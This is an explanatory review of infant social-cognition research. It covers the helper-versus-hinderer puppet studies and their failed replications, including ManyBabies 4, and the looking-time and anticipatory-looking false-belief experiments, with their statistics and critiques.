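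To prefer the helper because it helped, an infant must understand what the climber was trying to do. A push uphill helps only if the climber wants to reach the top. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom therefore showed other infants a red disc that had no eyes and never moved by itself. These infants chose about equally between the character that pushed the disc up and the one that pushed it down, so a liking for upward movement did not explain the first result. Woo (2023), in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents*, also linked understanding goals to judging helpers. Infants and toddlers differed in how they judged a pair of helpers, and the difference matched what children of each age understand about using one action as a means to another.

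The 2007 experiments also included a neutral character that neither helped nor hindered. Infants preferred the helper to the neutral character and the neutral character to the hinderer. In 2010, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom tested three-month-olds, who can't yet reach, by measuring how long they looked at each character. The infants looked longer at the helper than at the hinderer (13.1 seconds versus 6.2) and longer at the neutral character than at the hinderer (12.3 seconds versus 2.9), but about equally at the helper and the neutral character. Hamlin and her colleagues concluded that infants respond to bad behaviour at a younger age than they respond to good behaviour.

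### Bouncing or gaze

The climber bounced only after the helper had pushed it up. In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012) proposed that infants enjoy the bouncing and reach for whichever character they associate with it. They also proposed that infants dislike seeing a character collide with the climber. When the climber didn't bounce and infants chose between the helper and a neutral character that touched nobody, 7 of 8 ten-month-olds chose the neutral one. The researchers then varied where the climber bounced, with 16 infants in each group. Most infants chose the helper if the climber bounced at the top, and most chose the hinderer if it bounced at the bottom.

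Each of these results is weak by itself. A result of 12 of 16 is significant only in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Scarf and colleagues used such a test, as Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom had. The contrast between the two groups is more convincing, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1 time in 100.

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom replied that the new climber did not clearly seem to want to reach the top. They had fixed their own climber's pupils so that it always looked uphill, but the new climber's pupils were loose and rolled downhill. The new climber also moved at the same fast speed in both directions, kept rising between the helper's bumps and started down before the hinderer touched it. An infant could have thought it was going up and down as it pleased.

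Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested this reply with infants aged 6 to 11 months. She showed one group the original films and another the films that Scarf and colleagues had published. She then made new films in which the climber either looked uphill but never bounced, or bounced at the top but had loose pupils. The table lists her results beside the earlier ones.

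| Experiment | Climber's pupils | Where it bounced | Infants who chose the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarf and colleagues | Loose | Top | 12 of 16 |
| Scarf and colleagues | Loose | Bottom | 4 of 16 |
| Scarf and colleagues | Loose | Top and bottom | 8 of 16 |
| Hamlin, original films | Fixed uphill | Top | 20 of 24 |
| Hamlin, Scarf's films | Loose | Top | 9 of 24 |
| Hamlin, new films | Fixed uphill | Nowhere | 19 of 25 |
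| Hamlin, new films | Loose | Top | 12 of 25 |

In Hamlin's laboratory, infants preferred the helper when the climber did not bounce, and did not prefer it when the climber bounced but had loose pupils. Both results are hard to reconcile with the bouncing account. But she did not repeat the condition in which the climber bounced at the bottom, which had produced the most damaging result for her view. The difference between her two new films was also only just significant (chance would produce one that large about 4% of the time).

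The role of gaze is puzzling because, in earlier experiments, infants of similar ages seemed to infer the goals of eyeless balls and boxes from movement alone. Infants might have been expected to do the same in the last pair of films, where both climbers slowed as they rose and fell back as if they had failed. Hamlin suggested that gaze may be a stronger sign of a goal than movement. A climber that looks downhill while struggling uphill may also be more confusing than one with no eyes, and Hamlin proposed testing eyeless climbers for a related reason.

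### What other laboratories found

Hamlin and Wynn reported a similar preference in 2011 with other puppet shows. In one, a puppet tried to open a box to get a toy, and 75% of nine-month-olds later reached for the puppet that had helped. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, repeated this experiment twice, once as faithfully as they could and once with slight changes and different experimenters, and found no preference either time. Jason Cowell and Jean Decety found none with the hill show in children between one and two years old. Two other teams found a preference with a third show, in which one puppet returns a dropped ball and another takes it away, but one team found it only in infants over 15 months.

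Researchers often blame a failed replication on mistakes in the new team's procedure. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, took unusual care to avoid such mistakes. Brandon Woo and Hamlin gave the team animated films of the hill. The team tested 24 infants for practice and sent the recordings to Hamlin, who advised them on details such as not pulling the characters away while an infant was reaching. They started the real experiment only after she confirmed that their procedure was close enough to hers. Of the 32 infants they then tested, 16 chose the helper. The Bayes factor was 4.6 in favour of no preference, which is moderate evidence.

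The climber's eyes pointed to the top of the hill during its attempts, so gaze does not explain this failure. Insufficient exposure might explain it, since the infants saw only six events and their looking time fell by 22%, too little to count as habituation. But infants whose looking had fallen further were no more likely to choose the helper. Woo and Hamlin had used the same films, with mixed results. Among infants over a year old, 23 of 32 chose the helper, as did 21 of 32 eight-month-olds and 15 of 32 ten-month-olds.

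*Infants' evaluation of prosocial and antisocial agents* (Margoni and Surian, 2018) pooled 26 published and unpublished studies of infants' choices. On average, 64% of infants chose the character that had behaved better. The figure was 77% when one character gave things and the other took them, 69% when one shared fairly and the other unfairly, and 63% when one helped and the other hindered. Neither the infants' age nor the use of films instead of live shows made a significant difference. But Hamlin and her collaborators tended to find larger effects than independent laboratories did.

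Margoni and Surian also found signs of publication bias, so even 64% may be too high. One sign was that the spread of results among experiments with exactly 16 infants suggested that some had gone unpublished. If 64% of infants truly prefer the helper, only about a quarter of experiments with 16 infants will find 12 or more who choose it, and the rest will look like failures. A study needs about 100 infants to have an 80% chance of detecting a preference of that size. If 64% were right for the hill experiment, a result at least as strong as the one in 2007, when 26 of 28 infants chose the helper, would occur only about once in 2,000 experiments. Either Hamlin's live puppets produced a much stronger preference than later versions did, or the first samples were not typical.

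### ManyBabies 4

The ManyBabies consortium tried to settle the question with a far larger sample than any earlier study had used. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025), a registered report, presents the results of this project, ManyBabies 4. The infants watched a filmed puppet show similar to the one in Hamlin's 2015 experiments. ManyBabies lists Hamlin among the project's leaders, so the teams, unlike some earlier replicators, had the original researcher's help throughout.

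Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants and included 567 of them, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, in the analysis. Some infants watched the helper and the hinderer with the climber. Others saw a non-social version, in which one character pushed an inanimate object up the hill and the other pushed it down. The infants then chose a character by reaching for it.

| Condition | Character | Infants who chose it |
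|---|---|---|
| Social | Helper | 49.34% |
| Non-social | Pushed the object up | 55.85% |

Neither figure differed significantly from chance or from the other. The small difference between them was also the opposite of what would be expected, since infants should have cared about the direction of the push mainly when there was somebody to help. With roughly 300 infants in the social condition, a 95% confidence interval around 49.34% runs from about 44% to 55%, which excludes the 63% that Margoni and Surian estimated for helping scenes. Poor measurement alone probably doesn't explain the result. If 64% of infants truly preferred the helper but half of all infants reached at random, about 57% would choose the helper, which is still above the interval.

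The teams excluded 44% of the infants they tested, compared with 35% (53 of 151) in Hamlin's 2015 study and 37% in Schlingloff and colleagues' study. Hamlin excluded infants mostly for fussiness, mistakes in the procedure or failure to choose. A high exclusion rate would hide a real preference only if the infants who remained were less inclined to prefer helpers than those who were excluded, and nobody has given a strong reason to expect that.

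A 2025 correction by Lucca and colleagues withdrew the published paper's claim that infants who had habituated were more likely to choose the helper, or the character that pushed the object up, than infants who had not. The difference had come from the non-social condition, and they found no overall effect of habituation once they analysed both conditions properly. The Bayes factor of 1.7 against an effect doesn't settle the question, but it doesn't support the explanation that the infants simply needed to see more.

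Lucca and colleagues concluded that infants' preference for the helper in the hill scenario is weaker than earlier studies suggested, absent, or later to develop. There is little evidence that it develops later. Schlingloff and colleagues' 15-month-olds and Cowell and Decety's one-year-olds showed no preference, although Woo and Hamlin's oldest group did show one. The change from live puppets to film does not explain the weaker results well by itself, because Hamlin's two strongest results in 2015 also came from films. Film might still matter in combination with something else, such as how an experimenter in an unfamiliar laboratory presents the choice.

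Hamlin herself has recently struggled to replicate classic findings in her laboratory, though not online, as she discussed in *Episode 32* of the podcast It's Innate. She and the hosts considered whether the problem was specific to her work or a sign of a larger one in the field. If laboratory visits have changed, the cause might be how infants now react to strangers or to reaching for things that strangers offer. If the effect was always small, we would also expect it to appear in some settings and not others.

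Other researchers still defend the general claim. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, counted 13 supporting studies since the 2018 meta-analysis. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, acknowledge the failures, including ManyBabies 4, but argue that meta-analyses of all the studies show a robust overall preference for kind or fair characters. In response to the ManyBabies failure, a newer analysis, *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, combined 181 effect sizes from published and unpublished work.

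Pooling more studies doesn't remove the bias that comes from unpublished failures. Researchers can look for that bias and try to correct for it, but ManyBabies 4 avoided it from the start, so it is better evidence than any average of smaller studies on whether infants prefer a character that helps another up a hill. It did not test giving, fair sharing or protecting someone from attack, for which the published effects are often larger. Infants could prefer a character that shares fairly and still not care who pushed a circle up a slope, so those other findings now need tests of the same size.

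### Recognising help and liking the helper

An infant may choose at random because it didn't realise that the climber wanted to reach the top, because it understood this goal but didn't see the pushes as help and hindrance, or because it recognised the helper but had no preference for it. ManyBabies 4 recorded only the final choice, so its result can't distinguish these possibilities.

Models of helping make the steps explicit. In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman and colleagues let one agent's utility depend on another's. In simplified form, the utility of a push for the character that makes it is

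utility = w × (how much the climber gains) − cost,

where w is the weight that the character gives to the climber's interests. A helper has a positive weight and a hinderer a negative one, and a character that doesn't care has a weight of zero.

Suppose the climber wants to reach the top. A push up is worth 2 to the climber, a push down is worth −2, and any push subtracts 1 from the pusher's utility. The other character can push up, push down or do nothing, and it chooses by the same rule as before, with β set to 1. An observer starts out thinking the three weights are equally likely, then sees a push up.

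| | Helper (w = 1) | Doesn't care (w = 0) | Hinderer (w = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of pushing up | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Utility of staying out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Utility of pushing down | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| Probability of pushing up | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Posterior if the climber wants the top | 76% | 22% | 1% |
| Posterior if the climber is equally likely to want the top or the bottom | 39% | 22% | 39% |

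The last row shows that an observer needs to know the climber's goal to tell help from hindrance. If the observer can't tell whether the climber wants to go up or down, the push still suggests that the other character probably cares about the outcome, because pushing takes effort, but help and hindrance remain equally likely. This fits the near-even split among Hamlin's infants when the climber's pupils were loose.

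The model also accounts for what the helper knows. Someone who opens a door without knowing what is behind it has not shown concern for the person who wanted to get through. Hamlin, Ullman and three colleagues tested this in *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition* (2013), which combined infant experiments with a computational model. In the experiments, a puppet wanted one particular toy behind a barrier. According to a summary by Schlingloff and colleagues, infants preferred helpers only when the helpers knew the other character's goal. Other experiments suggested that infants prefer deliberate helpers to accidental ones and favour a character that tried but failed to help over one that tried but failed to hinder. Woo's 2022 study extended these questions to agents with false beliefs.

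A model like this predicts which character an observer will take to be the helper. Predicting that infants will prefer the helper requires a further assumption, that they are drawn to characters with a positive weight. The failure to replicate the hill experiment could count against that assumption while leaving the rest of the model intact. However, the supporting experiments with infants relied on the same kind of reaching choice, and several came from Hamlin's laboratory. If reaching is an unreliable measure, the more elaborate findings about knowledge and intention are uncertain too, since they depend on infants preferring helpers in one condition and not in another.

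### Longer looks at helping

Looking is easier to measure than reaching, and experimenters can measure it over a video call. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin tested 141 eleven-month-olds this way in three preregistered experiments, using the show with the dropped ball. When one puppet always returned the ball and another always took it, infants looked more at the helpful puppet. When a puppet acted uncharacteristically once after four consistent acts, one planned analysis found a preference for the more helpful puppet and others did not. When the uncharacteristic act came first, infants showed no sign of a preference.

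In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) showed five-day-old babies two short, looping films side by side. They tested 90 newborns, according to UBC Psychology's *Kindness counts—even to a five-day-old baby*. In the first experiment, one figure approached another in one film and avoided it in the other. In the second and third, one film showed helping and the other hindering. Geraci and colleagues found in all three experiments that newborns looked longer at the film that showed approaching or helping, but only in versions where the figures interacted socially.

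Geraci and colleagues argue that a basic ability to distinguish the two kinds of event needs hardly any experience, because five-day-old infants have had very little time to learn what help is. The non-social versions make it less likely that the newborns merely preferred a direction of movement, but the comparison isn't perfect. BPS Research Digest's *Newborns may have innate sense of prosocial behaviour* (2025) points out that newborns spent less time overall looking at the non-social films, perhaps because less was going on in them. That gave them less opportunity to show a preference for either side.

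Even if the newborns could tell the films apart because one was social and friendly, their looking doesn't show that they approved of it. Researchers here took longer looking to mean preference instead of surprise, but a newborn might find helping easier to follow, or livelier, without liking it better. The newborns also chose between events, whereas infants in the hill experiment have to remember who did what and choose between the characters afterwards.

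Older infants did not show the same pattern. Those in Hamlin's 2015 experiments looked about equally long after helping and hindering events, and Schlingloff and colleagues recorded looking times of 11.41 seconds after helping and 11.39 after hindering. These infants saw one event at a time, which may be a less sensitive test than showing two films side by side. Researchers could show both films together to infants at several ages, then let those who can reach choose between the characters. This would help establish whether the newborns' longer looks are related to a later preference for helpers.

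## Looking times when an agent is wrong about where a toy is

Someone who wants a toy will look for it where she believes it is, even if she is wrong. In *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) tested whether infants take such mistakes into account. They adapted the reaching experiments by hiding the toy in one of two boxes and sometimes moving it while the actor couldn't see.

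### A slice of watermelon and two boxes

A toy slice of watermelon lay between a yellow box and a green box. An actor opened doors at the back of the stage, played with the toy for a few seconds and hid it in the green box. On each of the next two trials, she reached into the green box again. Each infant then watched one of four scenes in which the toy or a box moved by itself. In the test, the actor opened the doors, reached into one of the boxes and held still while an observer timed how long the infant looked.

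If infants expect the actor to search where she thinks the toy is, they should look longer at the reach in the last column.

| What happened before the test | Where the toy is | Where the actor thinks it is | Reach that infants should look at longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actor watches the yellow box slide towards the green one and back | Green | Green | Yellow |
| The actor watches the toy move to the yellow box | Yellow | Yellow | Green |
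| The toy moves to the yellow box while the doors are shut | Yellow | Green | Yellow |
| The actor watches the toy move to the yellow box, then shuts the doors, and it moves back | Green | Yellow | Green |

An infant who expected the actor to reach wherever the toy was would show the opposite pattern in the last two rows. An infant who expected her to keep reaching into the green box would show the opposite pattern in the second and fourth rows. The fourth row is the hardest to explain without belief, because the toy is in the green box, the actor has only ever reached there, and only what she saw gives her a reason to reach into the yellow box.

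Onishi and Baillargeon tested 56 infants, with seven in each combination of scene and reach. They excluded another 14, four of them because their looking times were far from the average for their condition. In all four scenes, infants looked significantly longer at the reach that did not fit the actor's belief. The reported statistics imply a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations when the belief was false and 1.4 when it was true, compared with Kunin and colleagues' average of 0.29 for looking-time studies. The false-belief scenes were shown to 28 infants. If the true effect were half a standard deviation, a study of that size would detect it only about a quarter of the time.

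### Searching where she last saw it

Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman proposed a simpler explanation in the same year. Infants may have learned that people look for a thing where they last saw it. This rule makes the same prediction as belief attribution in every row of the table, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right. An infant who follows the rule must still keep track of what the actor has seen, but doesn't have to think of her as believing anything.

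Onishi and Baillargeon had considered this possibility and gave two reasons for rejecting it. First, they assumed that children are born with a system for explaining behaviour by mental states, which is much of what the two sides disagree about. Second, they mentioned new experiments in which infants predicted where an actor would search even though she had not seen the toy disappear and had to infer where it was. An infant who relied on rules would need a separate rule for each kind of clue.

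Later experiments also had results that the rule alone doesn't explain. *False belief in infancy*, a critical review by Cecilia Heyes (2014), covers more than 20 studies that reported positive results. In one from 2008, 18-month-olds saw someone move a ball from a box to a cup while an agent was away. If that person then told the agent that the ball was in the cup, infants looked longer when the agent reached for the box. If the person said only "I like the cup", they looked longer when the agent reached for the cup. The agent had last seen the ball in the box both times, so the rule would have to allow for what people hear as well as what they see. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Fourteen- to Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Use Explicit Linguistic Information*, again found that infants looked longer when the agent reached for the box after hearing where the ball was.

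In 2009, Rose Scott and Baillargeon tested whether 18-month-olds would expect an agent to mistake one object for another. The agent repeatedly put a key inside a toy penguin that came apart, and never chose a similar one-piece penguin. While she was away, a hand assembled the two-part penguin under a clear box and covered the other with an opaque box. An adult would expect her to think that the penguin in view was the one-piece penguin, and so to reach for the opaque box. The infants looked longer when she reached for the clear box. Infants who knew she had watched the penguins being covered looked longer when she reached for the opaque box.

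Yuyan Luo (2011) tested whether a false belief affects the preference that infants attribute to someone. Ten-month-olds saw an agent put down a block where an opaque screen would hide it from her. A hand removed the block while she was away. She then repeatedly reached for a cylinder, presumably thinking that she was choosing it over the block. When both objects were later visible, infants looked longer if she reached for the block than if she reached for the cylinder. If the screen was transparent and she could see that the block was gone, they looked about equally long in both cases. A rule about where people search doesn't explain this result, because the agent wasn't looking for anything hidden.

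### Novelty and forgetting

Heyes doubts that infants need even a rule about people. She argues that they look longer at colours, shapes and movements that differ from what they remember of the session. In Onishi and Baillargeon's display, they have seen the actor reach towards the green box three times and never towards the yellow one, so a reach to yellow is new, which explains the first row of the table. In the second row, the toy has just moved to yellow, so another movement that way is less novel, and infants look longer at the reach to green.

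The toy also moves to yellow in the third row, but Heyes argues that infants forget this move because the actor's sudden return disrupts their memory of what came just before. Psychologists call this effect retroactive interference and have found it in infants, adults, monkeys and pigeons. In the fourth row, Heyes argues, the actor's return makes infants forget the toy's last move, back to green, but not its earlier move to yellow.

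This explanation depends on some convenient assumptions. One is that a single movement of the toy counts for more than three reaches by the actor. In its notes, *False Belief in Infancy* attributes this to how recently the toy moved, and suggests testing the idea by varying the number of trials and the delays. Infants in every condition, including the true-belief ones, also saw the actor appear when she opened the doors at the start of the test, so Heyes has to assume that her appearance was more disruptive when she had been out of sight as the toy moved.

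Heyes extends the account to the other experiments by including what infants imagine. In her view, infants who hear that the ball is in the cup picture it there, which makes a reach to the cup less novel. For Luo's experiment, she suggests that the square, opaque screen looked like a block, so the agent seemed to move away from a block each time the agent reached for the cylinder. This explanation seems strained, but Heyes applies the same few principles throughout and proposes ways to test them. She concludes that the evidence doesn't favor either explanation over the other.

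To test whether infants respond only to novelty, Heyes recommended replacing the agents with inanimate objects that move in the same way. If novelty alone explains the results, they should not change. She also recommended giving infants first-hand experience that they could use to work out what someone else can see.

In a 2011 experiment, Atsushi Senju and his colleagues measured predictive looking, rather than surprise, in 18-month-olds. Some of the infants first played with an opaque blindfold, and others with a trick one that looked the same but that they could see through. They then watched an agent put on a blindfold. While she was wearing it, a puppet took a toy out of a box and removed it from the scene. When she took the blindfold off, infants who had played with the opaque one looked first, and longer, towards the box where she had last seen the toy. Those who had played with the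 trick one showed no preference.

Since all the infants saw the same events in the test, the difference must come from their earlier experience. But the trick blindfold may have distracted infants less, leaving them more likely to notice that the toy had gone. Heyes also points out that infants could have recognised thick and thin cloth from home, because the experimenters held the blindfolds some way from their faces during training. The infants may have seen at home how people behave behind each kind of cloth. She suggests having infants wear two visors that differ only in colour and in whether the infants can see through them.

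Jessica Yott and Diane Poulin-Dubois tried to weaken the search rule directly by teaching 18-month-olds that toys are never where someone last put them. In a version of the test in the table's third row, the infants still looked longer when the actor reached for the toy's real location. If they had been using a rule based on where things usually turn up, the training might have disrupted it, but every infant received the training, so we can't tell whether it made any difference. The training also concerned where objects are rather than where people look for them.

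### False belief or ignorance

Infants might understand that an actor doesn't know where the toy is without expecting her to look in the wrong place. A 2007 study by Luca Surian, Stefania Caldi and Dan Sperber fits this possibility. Thirteen-month-olds watched an animated caterpillar repeatedly go to a piece of cheese on one side instead of an apple on the other. A hand then swapped the foods. When the caterpillar could see the foods, infants looked longer if it went to the apple. When tall screens blocked its view, infants looked for about the same time whichever food it went to.

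The tall screens also made the food harder for infants to see, so a second experiment used only tall screens and varied whether the caterpillar was present during the swap. The results were the same. An infant who thought the absent caterpillar held a false belief should have expected it to return to the old side, where the apple now was, but these infants seem to have had no expectation.

Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2018), in *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands*, found the same lack of preference in much larger samples. They tested infants between 17 and 20 months old with a toy tomato and two boxes. An actor put the tomato in one box, went out of view, and came back after it had moved to the other. Each infant saw her reach into both boxes on separate trials, in varying order. After the first version failed, the team changed the procedure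 on Onishi and Baillargeon's advice. They replaced a curtain with doors and had a visible second person move the tomato, so that infants wouldn't think the actor knew it could move by itself.

| Version | Infants | Looking when she searched where she had left it | Looking when she searched where it really was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curtain, tomato moved by itself | 43 | 21.0 seconds | 18.3 seconds |
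| Doors, second person moved it | 79 | 18.1 seconds | 16.5 seconds |

Neither difference was significant, and both were in the opposite direction from what false-belief understanding predicts. The comparison closest to the original uses only each infant's first test trial. In the larger sample, infants looked for 17.6 seconds when the actor's search matched the actor's belief and 17.4 seconds when it did not. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations in the predicted direction, far below the original effect.

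These were not direct replications. Powell and colleagues ran no true-belief condition, so they can't show that their infants would have expected even an actor who knew where the tomato was to find it. Their infants had also seen the actor put the tomato in both boxes during familiarization, whereas Onishi and Baillargeon's had seen her reach only into the green one. This difference largely removes the novelty that Heyes thinks produced the original effect, so her account might predict a null result here too.

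Other laboratories disagree about whether infants expect a mistaken search. Birgit Träuble and two colleagues reported in 2010 that 15-month-olds did expect one, in a task where a ball rolled along a tilting beam. Powell and colleagues put the effect at 0.58 standard deviations, and their own first sample had a 96% chance of detecting an effect that large. They also list several studies by Yott, Poulin-Dubois and others in which infants expected an actor to find a toy she had kept in view, but had no particular expectation if she held a false belief. Macaques show a similar pattern.

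Powell and colleagues think that 18-month-olds probably keep track of whether someone is aware of an object, but don't reliably use false beliefs to predict actions. The penguin study is evidence against this. In one condition, both boxes were clear or both were opaque, so the agent couldn't tell which held the two-part penguin, and infants looked about equally at either reach. They looked longer at one reach only when she had reason to make a specific mistake. The evidence that toddlers track ignorance is also uncertain. Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, reports that the predictive glances of 521 toddlers did not differ between a knowledgeable agent and an ignorant one.

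Infants may also not treat a belief as specific to one person. In *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, infants watched an actor form a true or false belief about a toy cup, but a different person reached during the test. The study concluded that infants extended the first person's belief to the second. In similar experiments on goals, infants did not expect a new person to want what the first person had wanted. If infants treat beliefs differently from goals, they may be responding more to the sequence of events than to what a particular person thinks.

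### A bystander's belief about a ball

Kovács, Téglás and Endress (2010), in *The social sense*, reported that seven-month-olds are affected by what someone else believes. The infants watched a cartoon Smurf beside a screen. A ball rolled out from behind the screen and back again, and the screen fell to reveal the ball. In the test trials, the screen fell and there was nothing behind it. The researchers varied what the ball had done beforehand and how much of it the Smurf had seen.

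| The ball's movements | What the Smurf saw | Infant should think the ball is | Smurf should think the ball is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out and back | All of it | Behind the screen | Behind the screen |
| Out, back and out again | All of it | Gone | Gone |
| Out, back and out again | All but the last move | Gone | Behind the screen |

Infants looked longer at the empty space in the first case than in the second, as they would if they had expected a ball there. They also looked longer in the third case than in the second, although they had seen the ball leave in both. Kovács and colleagues concluded that infants automatically register what others believe, and that others' beliefs affect infants much as their own do. The Smurf never searched for the ball, so a rule about where people search predicts no difference in looking time.

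Heyes's explanation does predict a difference in looking times. In the third case, the Smurf's return just after the ball has left could make infants forget that the ball left. They would then expect to see a ball, regardless of what the Smurf thought. The difference persisted when a pile of boxes appeared in the test instead of the Smurf. Heyes attributes this to the boxes suddenly filling an empty space. The difference disappeared when the screen stayed up, but neither explanation predicts one then, because infants couldn't see whether the ball was missing.

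Kovács and colleagues also tested adults, who pressed one key when the character left, to show that they were paying attention, and another as soon as they saw a ball behind the falling screen. When the adults themselves had no reason to expect the ball, they responded faster if the character thought it was there. *A second look at automatic theory of mind* (Phillips, Ong and colleagues, 2015) showed that the attention check produced this effect.

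The character left at different times in different conditions, between about 11 and 17 seconds into the video, and people had to respond when he left, as an attention check. People are slower to respond if they have just responded to something else, so a late check slowed their reaction to the ball. Phillips and colleagues first replicated the original result in three experiments. The pattern of reaction times remained when they placed a wall between the character and the ball so that he couldn't see it, and when they replaced the character with a light that people responded to at the same times. It disappeared when they kept the character but always gave the check at the same moment. When they varied the timing of the check independently of belief, each second's delay slowed the later response by about 10 to 12 milliseconds.

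This artefact can't explain the infant result, because infants had no keys to press. Phillips and colleagues say their experiments don't undermine that result. But the experiments remove the support that the adult result gave to the idea that people track beliefs automatically from infancy onwards. Phillips and colleagues also note that in the videos, the character's belief varies along with the timing and order of events. In the crucial comparison for infants, the ball makes the same moves both times, but the Smurf leaves and returns at different points. Adding a wall that kept the Smurf from ever seeing the ball would help, because he would have no belief about it but his return would be just as distracting.

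*Seeing the World From Others' Perspective* tested the same idea without using looking times. Fourteen-month-olds watched objects go into a box and then reached inside for them. Infants of this age search longer when they think something is still in the box. The study reported that what another person believed was there also affected their searching. Searching is easier to interpret than a long look at an empty space, though an infant who had lost track of the objects might also keep searching.

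## Where toddlers look before a mistaken agent acts

Someone who expects a mistaken person to search in the wrong place may look there before the person acts. In 1994, Wendy Clements and Josef Perner used children's glances to test their understanding of false belief. In their story, a mouse, Sam, did not know that his cheese had been moved from one box to another. Sam's home had an exit beside each box, and the experimenter wondered aloud where Sam would look. Most young three-year-olds glanced at the exit beside the original box, but when asked, they said Sam would come out of the other one. Children younger than about two years and eleven months did not glance at the exit beside the original box.

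In *Action Anticipation through Attribution of False Belief By Two-Year-Olds*, Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007) suspected that the spoken prompt had misled the younger children, who may assume that any question containing "where" is about the hidden object. They removed the words and reported that two-year-olds look to where a mistaken person is about to reach. Researchers often cited this result as evidence that very young children understand false beliefs. Other laboratories then failed to reproduce it, and eventually two of the original researchers failed to as well.

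### A ball, two boxes and a ringing phone

The children, about 25 months old, watched films of a woman sitting behind a panel with two windows and a closed box in front of each. In the first film, a puppet bear put a ball in the left-hand box while she watched. The windows lit up, a chime sounded, and after a pause she reached through the left-hand window and took out the ball. In the second film, the bear used the right-hand box. Children could learn from these familiarisation films that the woman wanted the ball and that the light and chime came just before she reached for it. The researchers kept only the children who, in the second film, looked at the correct window before it opened.

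In the test film, the bear again put the ball in the left-hand box. Half of the children saw the bear move it to the right-hand box while the woman was still watching. A phone then rang, she turned away, and the bear took the ball off the stage, so she should think the ball was in the right-hand box. For the other half, the phone rang before the bear moved the ball. The woman missed both the move and the removal, so she should think the ball was still in the left-hand box. In both versions she turned back, the windows lit up and the chime sounded. She wore a visor so that her eyes wouldn't give children a clue.

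Of the 20 children in the final sample, 17 looked first at the window where the woman should expect to find the ball. They included 9 of the 10 who saw her watch the move and 8 of the 10 who saw her miss it. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 3 times in 1,000. The children also spent almost twice as long looking at that window as at the other.

The experimenters had the bear take the ball away because children may look wherever the ball is, whatever the woman believes. Researchers call this the pull of the real. Removing the ball also helps to separate false belief from ignorance. In Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment, the actor falsely believed that the toy was in the empty box. An infant who simply assumed that ignorant people search in the wrong place would also have expected her to choose that box. When both boxes are empty, either choice is wrong, so this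 assumption doesn't predict which one she will choose.

The two versions also ruled out some simple strategies. A child who always looked at the ball's last hiding place would be right when the woman had seen the move but wrong when she had missed it, and the reverse is true for a child who always looked at the first hiding place. But Southgate and colleagues acknowledged that Perner and Ruffman's rule, that people search where they last saw an object, predicts the correct window in both versions.

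The final sample left out 16 of the 36 children tested, 11 of them because they had not looked at the correct window in the second familiarisation film. This rule seemed sensible at the time, because a child's gaze can't reveal what the child thinks the woman believes unless the child is trying to predict her reach, but it later turned out to be the experiment's main weakness.

### Two attempts to repeat it

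In *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018) refilmed the scenes, using only the version in which the woman misses the move. In their first experiment, 27 of 48 two- and three-year-olds did not look at the correct window in the second familiarisation film. They then registered a stricter replication and planned to test children aged 25 months until 50 had met the original criteria. After 78 children, only 17 had done so. At that rate they would have needed to test about 230, so they stopped.

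Neither group of children looked first at the belief-consistent window more often than chance, and the 17 looked significantly longer at the wrong window. Adults did better, though a quarter also failed to anticipate the reach during familiarisation.

In the new films for the second experiment, the woman reached 3.75 seconds after the light and chime began, compared with 2.75 seconds in the original films. The longer delay might have made it harder for toddlers to connect the signal with the reach.

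Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, avoided this problem by using the original films. The team, which included Victoria Southgate and Gergely Csibra, registered its analyses in advance and tested 160 two-year-olds, half in Copenhagen and half in Budapest. They changed the films only by replacing the ringing phone with a bell, in case toddlers in 2019 didn't recognise the old ringtone.

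| Study | Age | Tested | Met the criteria | Looked first at the belief-consistent window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southgate and colleagues | 25 months | 36 | 20 | 17 (85%) |
| Schuwerk and colleagues, first experiment | 2 to 3 years | 51 | 20 | 7 (35%) |
| Schuwerk and colleagues, second experiment | 25 months | 78 | 17 | 6 (35%) |
| Schuwerk and colleagues, second experiment | Adults | 115 | 54 | 36 (67%) |
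| Kampis and colleagues | 25 months | 160 | 49 | 22 (45%) |

Kampis and colleagues excluded 70 children for inattention, errors in the procedure or not looking at either side during the test. Of the other 90, 49 looked first to the correct side in the second familiarisation film, close to the 45 expected by chance.

### Why the belief trials became uninterpretable

In the familiarisation films, the woman has seen the ball go into the box, so a child only has to expect her to reach for it. If children don't look ahead even then, their glances in the test film can't show whether they understand her false belief. A child might understand it and still not tend to look where people are about to reach.

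Keeping only the children who looked at the correct window doesn't solve this problem, because half of those who look at random will pass by luck. Suppose some of the 90 children anticipated the reach and the rest looked at random. Only about 8 would need to anticipate it to produce 49 correct looks, since 41 of the other 82 would be right by chance. Even if all 8 understood false belief perfectly, we would expect about 58% of the 49 to look at the correct window in the test. The actual figure was 45%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 32% to 59%, so the result is compatible with either perfect understanding among the few who anticipated or no understanding at all.

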